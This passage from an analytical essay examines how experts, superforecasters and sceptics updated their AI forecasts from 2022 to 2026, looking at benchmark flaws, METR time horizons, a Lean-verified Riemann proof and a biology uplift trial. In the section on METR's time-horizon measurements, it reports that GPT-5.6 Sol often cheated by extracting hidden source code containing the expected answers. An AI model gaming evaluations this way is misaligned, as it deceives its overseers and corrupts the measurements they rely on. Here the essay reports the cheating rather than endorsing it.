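The forecasters gave their answers in 2022, so neither figure shows that anyone ignored evidence. The published score does not reflect how they responded to the next three years of results. A superforecaster who would have said 40 per cent in June 2025 is still on record with a far lower number. The tournament therefore provides good evidence that forecasters underestimated the results, but almost no evidence about whether they made Ben-Zvi's error.

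### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), comes closer to a test because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 120 of the experts were computer scientists or worked in industry. The others were economists and research staff at policy think tanks, so not all the experts build AI systems.

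LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems, the most difficult of which are grouped as "hard". FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. The 80 per cent time horizon, a measure from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, is the length of software task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. METR defines length as the time a skilled person would need, so a three-hour horizon does not mean that the model itself works for three hours.

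The results below come from two Forecasting Research Institute publications, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the panel.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
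|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | Median expert, November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Median expert, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% in September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

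The LiveCodeBench Pro miss is smaller than it looks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached the score that the median expert had expected for the end of 2030, but it was tested on only 15 problems, from an earlier set for the third quarter of 2025. When the panel answered, the best models had each solved one problem, or about 7 per cent. The experts' forecast of 14 per cent meant roughly two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. Todd gives a higher score, 53 per cent by the end of 2025, but the institute's figure is safer because it wrote the question.

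The experts had expected the best score to double within a year. The score rose faster than that, but expecting it to double is not the same as believing it had a ceiling, and they answered before the contrary result came.

The time-horizon forecast is harder to judge. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, slightly above METR's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes. In May, with more than seven months of the year left, the forecast looked too low but had not yet been proved wrong. METR published its figure on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, and many panelists had probably answered by then.

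The panel expected the best 80 per cent horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had estimated earlier in April that METR's horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, the 80 per cent horizon would reach about six hours by the end of the year, which was also Todd's forecast.

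The panel's longer forecast implies a much sharper slowdown. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80 per cent reliability by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, which at the panel's seven-month rate would be complete in the autumn of 2027. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 would imply a doubling time of about two and a half years or more. The two medians may come from different people, and many experts may not have compared their two answers. Still, this is the closest the panel's forecasts come to implying a capability ceiling. Superforecasters, who said 2028, expected a much milder slowdown.

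Todd explains how he came to expect too little. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable response to uncertainty, and he says he had corrected it by the end of 2025. He had also misread low test scores. If a score grows exponentially, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 per cent, but it looks negligible.

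He argued before most people that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in showing that others were too cautious, but he also reports the forecasts that count against him. His own estimate for AI revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and he thinks they were right.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

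Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics more than almost anything else. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The LEAP experts were less sceptical, giving a median 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these problems by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

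On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

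The LEAP experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would help to solve such a problem by 2040. AI did so in 2026, but the early date is weak evidence against their forecast, which could have allowed a fair chance of success by then. Todd's estimate of a 7 per cent chance by December 2027 is easier to fault, and he calls it "woefully off".

As late as July, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Just before the announcement they expected it around 2035, so in four months they had revised in the right direction by at least five years. He warns that many users never return to update their forecasts, and that the real expectation was probably earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

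Forecasters may leave an old forecast unrevised because they have forgotten it or because they still believe it, but only the second case resembles what Ben-Zvi found in the five governments he studied. Even attentive users had little time to reassess, since Alpöge's own timeline of the advances behind the proof begins on 6 October.

Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on why this result should change more minds than earlier ones. Until then, a sceptic could say that AI was solving whichever famous problems suited it. A sceptic could explain each new theorem this way, much as Stalin explained each additional German division as blackmail. The explanation works less well for the Riemann Hypothesis because, according to Yudkowsky, people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

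Some forecasters may then have raised their estimates too much. Within about a week, real-money markets went from a 5 per cent chance to a more than 50 per cent chance that someone would settle another Millennium problem, P versus NP, before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks 5 per cent was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

### Whether long-range dates moved

A closer test of Ben-Zvi's thesis is whether people changed their general view of AI after their short-range forecasts failed. The longest record comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results:

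| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The forecast date hardly moved in the first six years and then came 17 years closer in about two. That is a large revision for researchers as a group, but AI Impacts did not survey a fixed group of people. For the latest survey it invited authors who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and it analysed 1,580 answers. It thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. Some of the movement could come from a change in who answered rather than from people changing their minds.

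The answers were also inconsistent. Respondents to the same survey predicted that machines would do every task better than people by 2042, but would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, although that is presumably one of those tasks. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Differences in wording may explain part of this. Still, because the date moved by decades depending on the question, it is hard to argue that researchers were clinging to a settled belief.

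LEAP followed individual forecasters over time. For the first question it repeated, the institute asked the panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale it used, level 7 is the technology of a decade, level 8 of a century and level 9 of a millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

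These are modest changes, though each level is a large step. Whether they were too small depends on how much programming or mathematics scores should affect forecasts of society in 2040, which nobody knows. An economist could accept every test result and still think that businesses will take decades to reorganise around AI. In the same survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. To meet the institute's demanding standard for AGI, a system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions.

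The people who revised most had already expected fast progress. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, reviews its forecasts several times a year. In April 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had raised his estimate of how fast METR's horizon was growing and, because a new Claude model had impressed him, cut the horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. In the terms used for the conception, he changed both the condition and his estimate of how near AI was to meeting it.

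In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a METR report published on 5 November estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. The most aggressive version of the group's model had put the probability of so large an effect below 4 per cent. Within five days, Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all said they expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030.

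The forecasters clearly reopened the question, and they went on to examine why their model had failed. But this case does not show that people will give up a belief that AI is limited, because the evidence moved the group further in the direction it already leaned. In the earlier table of four combinations, the case belongs with governments that expect war and see signs of it, where the danger is overreaction.

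Critics accuse the group and others like it of revising their expectations too late or too far. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says many people who revised theirs after the METR report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace. He also worries that some are now overcorrecting. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data as proprietary.

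Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more basic objection. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. Many people who forecast late dates accept that AI may automate this research, but think progress will stall elsewhere because companies cannot easily collect data on other kinds of work. A fast-moving Anthropic is about as likely on their view as on the opposite one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so the report gives them little reason to change their minds. If he is right, someone who read the METR report and kept a forecast of 2050 did not make the error Ben-Zvi described.

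Forecasters who discount test scores have further support from Naam, who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. Those who discount the scores for this reason have weighed the evidence, even if they turn out to be wrong. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, which is harder to discount because customers paid for real use.

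### What LeCun and Marcus say AI cannot do

The survey respondents mostly gave dates without explaining what they thought AI could not do. Two well-known sceptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, have been more explicit.

LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, responded to the Riemann proof after Elon Musk called it a sign of superintelligence. In a 22 November post, reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he pointed out that there were still no level-5 autonomous cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

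The Riemann proof doesn't contradict any of this, since LeCun was talking about physical skills and how much practice a system needs. Readers objected that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of experience of the world. The driverless cars weaken his example but don't meet the standard he set. His post lists things AI has not done yet, but it gives no date and no limit on what AI can do, so nobody can score it as a forecast or say how much he should have revised his views.

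Todd reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics. Todd also reports that Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". If Todd describes the exchange fairly, Marcus's remark is the clearest example here of a stated belief that later results contradicted. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but does not mention his earlier remark.

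Marcus argues that people have misread the result. He thinks that current AI could not have produced the proof without Alpöge, who guided the work for months, and that AGI would not have needed him. Marcus also stresses that the work relied heavily on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. He doubts that the method will carry over to fields such as medicine and business, because a computer can't check a medical judgement or a business decision the way it can check a proof. He compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which astonished people but had little other effect.

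Alpöge's account supports part of this. He wrote that he had guided Claude to the right starting point and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus also said that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques, but Alpöge describes new ideas in Fourier analysis and an unexpected suggestion from Claude that mattered to the argument. Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but mathematicians will have to judge how original it is.

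No result can prove a sceptic wrong if he raises his estimate of AI's limits after each one. Marcus has a partial defence, because he says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. One would expect a proof in Lean from that prediction, so he could keep it while giving up what he said about Schmidt. He also names biology, business and robotics as fields where the methods behind the proof should be of little use, so others know where to look for contrary evidence. But he does not say what result in those fields would change his mind, or how long he expects AI to keep falling short.

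## AI results that claimed too much

A forecaster who raises his estimate after every impressive AI result can be as wrong as one who never raises it. A government that mobilised on every report would have many false alarms. Similarly, an AI result can be a false alarm if it does not measure what the forecaster wants to predict.

Under Bayes' rule, discounting a result means claiming that its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that AI can do a certain job. If a high test score is ten times as likely when AI can do the job as when it can't, a high score should raise his estimate to 71 per cent. But if a system that can't do the job is half as likely to score well as one that can, because it saw the answers in training, the estimate should rise to only 33 per cent. Discounting a result therefore makes a factual claim about the test that people can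 check.

### Faulty marking and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each comes from a bug or feature request that programmers had already resolved in an open-source project. The AI model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the change, and passes if its new code satisfies tests it cannot see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the tests require a function name that is not in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

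The 59.4 per cent applies only to those 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84 per cent.

Material from the test had leaked to some models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. Because faulty tests lowered scores and leaked solutions raised them, nobody could tell from a score how well a model would do on new problems.

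This affected forecasters who expected fast progress. In a survey analysed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median forecaster expected the best score to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached only 80.9 per cent. Epoch's author doubted that flawed questions explained the gap, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent and models had together solved 87 per cent of the problems. OpenAI's audit makes that explanation more plausible, and leaked solutions could account for some of the 87 per cent.

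OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

### One model with several scores

A test can also give very different scores for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple computer games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for the model on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

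The difference came mainly from the software connecting the model to the games. ARC Prize uses the same standard set-up for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes a model writes for itself. The other set-up uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's features |
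|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard figures are the right ones for comparing companies, while the others show what OpenAI's customers can get from Astra. Many reports mistakenly mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard set-up. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had done this itself. On the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

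GPT-5.6 Sol had already caused a different problem for METR. In June, METR (2026) estimated the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
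|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding all such attempts leaves no data on several long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest amounted to nearly seven working weeks.

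METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend, and from other scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR had a better reason to rely on a general belief than the Israeli analysts of 1973, who did so when the evidence was awkward. It had shown that its own measurement was nearly uninformative, and in that case Bayes' rule leaves the forecaster close to the prior.

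### What people achieved with AI

Even an accurate score can mislead forecasters about what people will be able to do with AI. A post published by METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 an OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Its author had helped run a randomised trial of whether such models would let beginners do laboratory work.

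*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, held in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

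Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results came out. The median forecast was 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Superforecasters had been too cautious about AI in mathematics, but here they came closest, forecasting 16 per cent for the AI group. Virologists forecast 40 per cent.

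The trial does not show that AI was useless. Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks suggests that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from about 0.75 to 2.6. AI therefore quite likely gave a modest benefit, but is unlikely to have given a very large one.

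The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Many also made limited use of the models, and 40 per cent never uploaded an image. The METR post adds that a trial of this kind measures the users' skill together with the model's ability, so it may underestimate what practised users could do. The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

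AI has greatly increased how much code people write but has had a much smaller effect on what they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The full set of tools, including agents that work without supervision, raised the number of commits, or recorded changes to code, by 180 per cent. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and made only 30 per cent more releases. App stores had more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

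Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks. People still have to review code, decide what to release and find users, so writing code faster helps only until work piles up at the next stage. The study is not an experiment, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Still, a forecast of software output based on the volume of code would have been badly wrong.

Measurements of developers' speed are less consistent. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by METR, which found that AI tools made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive. According to the AI Futures Project, a later METR study found that AI made people between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that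 AI made them about four times as fast. The estimates don't strictly contradict one another, because the people, tools and tasks differed, but the Anthropic survey had no comparison group and the staff may well have overestimated the benefit.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress has also overestimated its pace so far. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes progress month by month, with AI fully automating programming and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), compared the numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

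The figure depends on how they averaged. They grouped the predictions by subject, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Without grouping, the predictions would have had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. They chose to group them because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. This seems fair, and it made their own forecast look worse.

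One of the scenario's largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best score reached only 74.5 per cent. Faulty problems explain at most a small part of the miss, because the best model was still about nine points below the highest honest score that OpenAI's audit implies. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at an annual rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

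Another miss came from overestimating how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario was written, before METR had published its 2025 trial. The forecasters later explained that their estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about what they had originally believed it to be in early 2025. The low grade on this measure therefore partly reflects a mistake about conditions at the time of writing, which a trial of AI in use could have prevented.

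In August 2026 the authors raised the overall figure to between 70 and 90 per cent. They had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the increase does not prove that progress had sped up. They judged that the scenario was also wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects as described, and about the American public, which was much less concerned about AI than they had predicted.

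A scenario's timeline can differ from its writers' own forecasts. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland himself had expected superhuman programming in about 2030. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the events set in 2027 would arrive between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The scenario was too fast, but this was a much smaller error than expecting AI to solve a famous mathematical problem in the 2050s.

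### A sound discount or an excuse

A forecaster who never wants to change his mind can use any of these objections, because no test or trial is perfect. One check is whether he applies his objection in both directions. If he says SWE-bench Verified scores mean little because solutions leaked, he cannot also cite their slow rise in late 2025 as evidence that AI has stalled.

A better safeguard is to state in advance which result would change the forecast. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to do this for the biology trial. The median forecaster gave a 0.3 per cent chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 killing at least 100,000 people or causing $1 trillion of damage. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, the median forecast would rise to 0.7 per cent.

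After learning the actual result, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2 per cent. They also predicted that a repeat with 2026 models would find a success rate of about 7 per cent with AI. If it finds 25 per cent, they will have trouble explaining the result away, because they have already said what such a result would mean.

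ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it was not making an excuse when it repeated this after Astra scored 99.9 per cent. But it had expected AI to need more moves than people, even in games it could solve. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its expectation had been wrong for the leading models.

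Often nobody has named a result in advance, and the only check left is whether the objection holds up in a corrected test. In July 2026 OpenAI objected that ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up was holding back GPT-5.6 Sol. It switched on two settings, one to retain the model's reasoning and one to condense long conversations, and reported the effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its objection held up when ARC Prize's own runs with Astra in September showed a similarly large effect.

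The opposite happened with FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier opened in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch published a revised version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of a correction of errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6 per cent on the 43 corrected Tier 4 problems, according to the technology news site QbitAI, or 98 per cent according to OpenAI. Before that result, a sceptic could reasonably have distrusted scores on a test with so many errors.

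The errors are no longer a reason to discount high FrontierMath scores, and anyone who did so should now raise their estimate of what AI can do in mathematics. They may still doubt, as Marcus does, that the skill carries over to medicine or business. No FrontierMath score can settle that doubt, so it needs a separate test, such as another laboratory trial with newer models.

People who expect fast progress need to name results too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes it for being imprecise and lacking intermediate predictions that people could check earlier. The AI Futures Project did better by calculating that, at the pace of *AI 2027*, AI would by the end of 2026 complete programming tasks that take people about three working weeks 80 per cent of the time. In May, the best figure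 METR had published was about three hours.

If the figure is still only hours in December, that should count against the scenario's pace. But METR's tasks are too short to measure a three-week horizon reliably, so a result near the prediction would be hard to confirm. The group has since added two other ways to forecast automated programming, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. It gives most weight to the speed-up, although that estimate still relies partly on company surveys.
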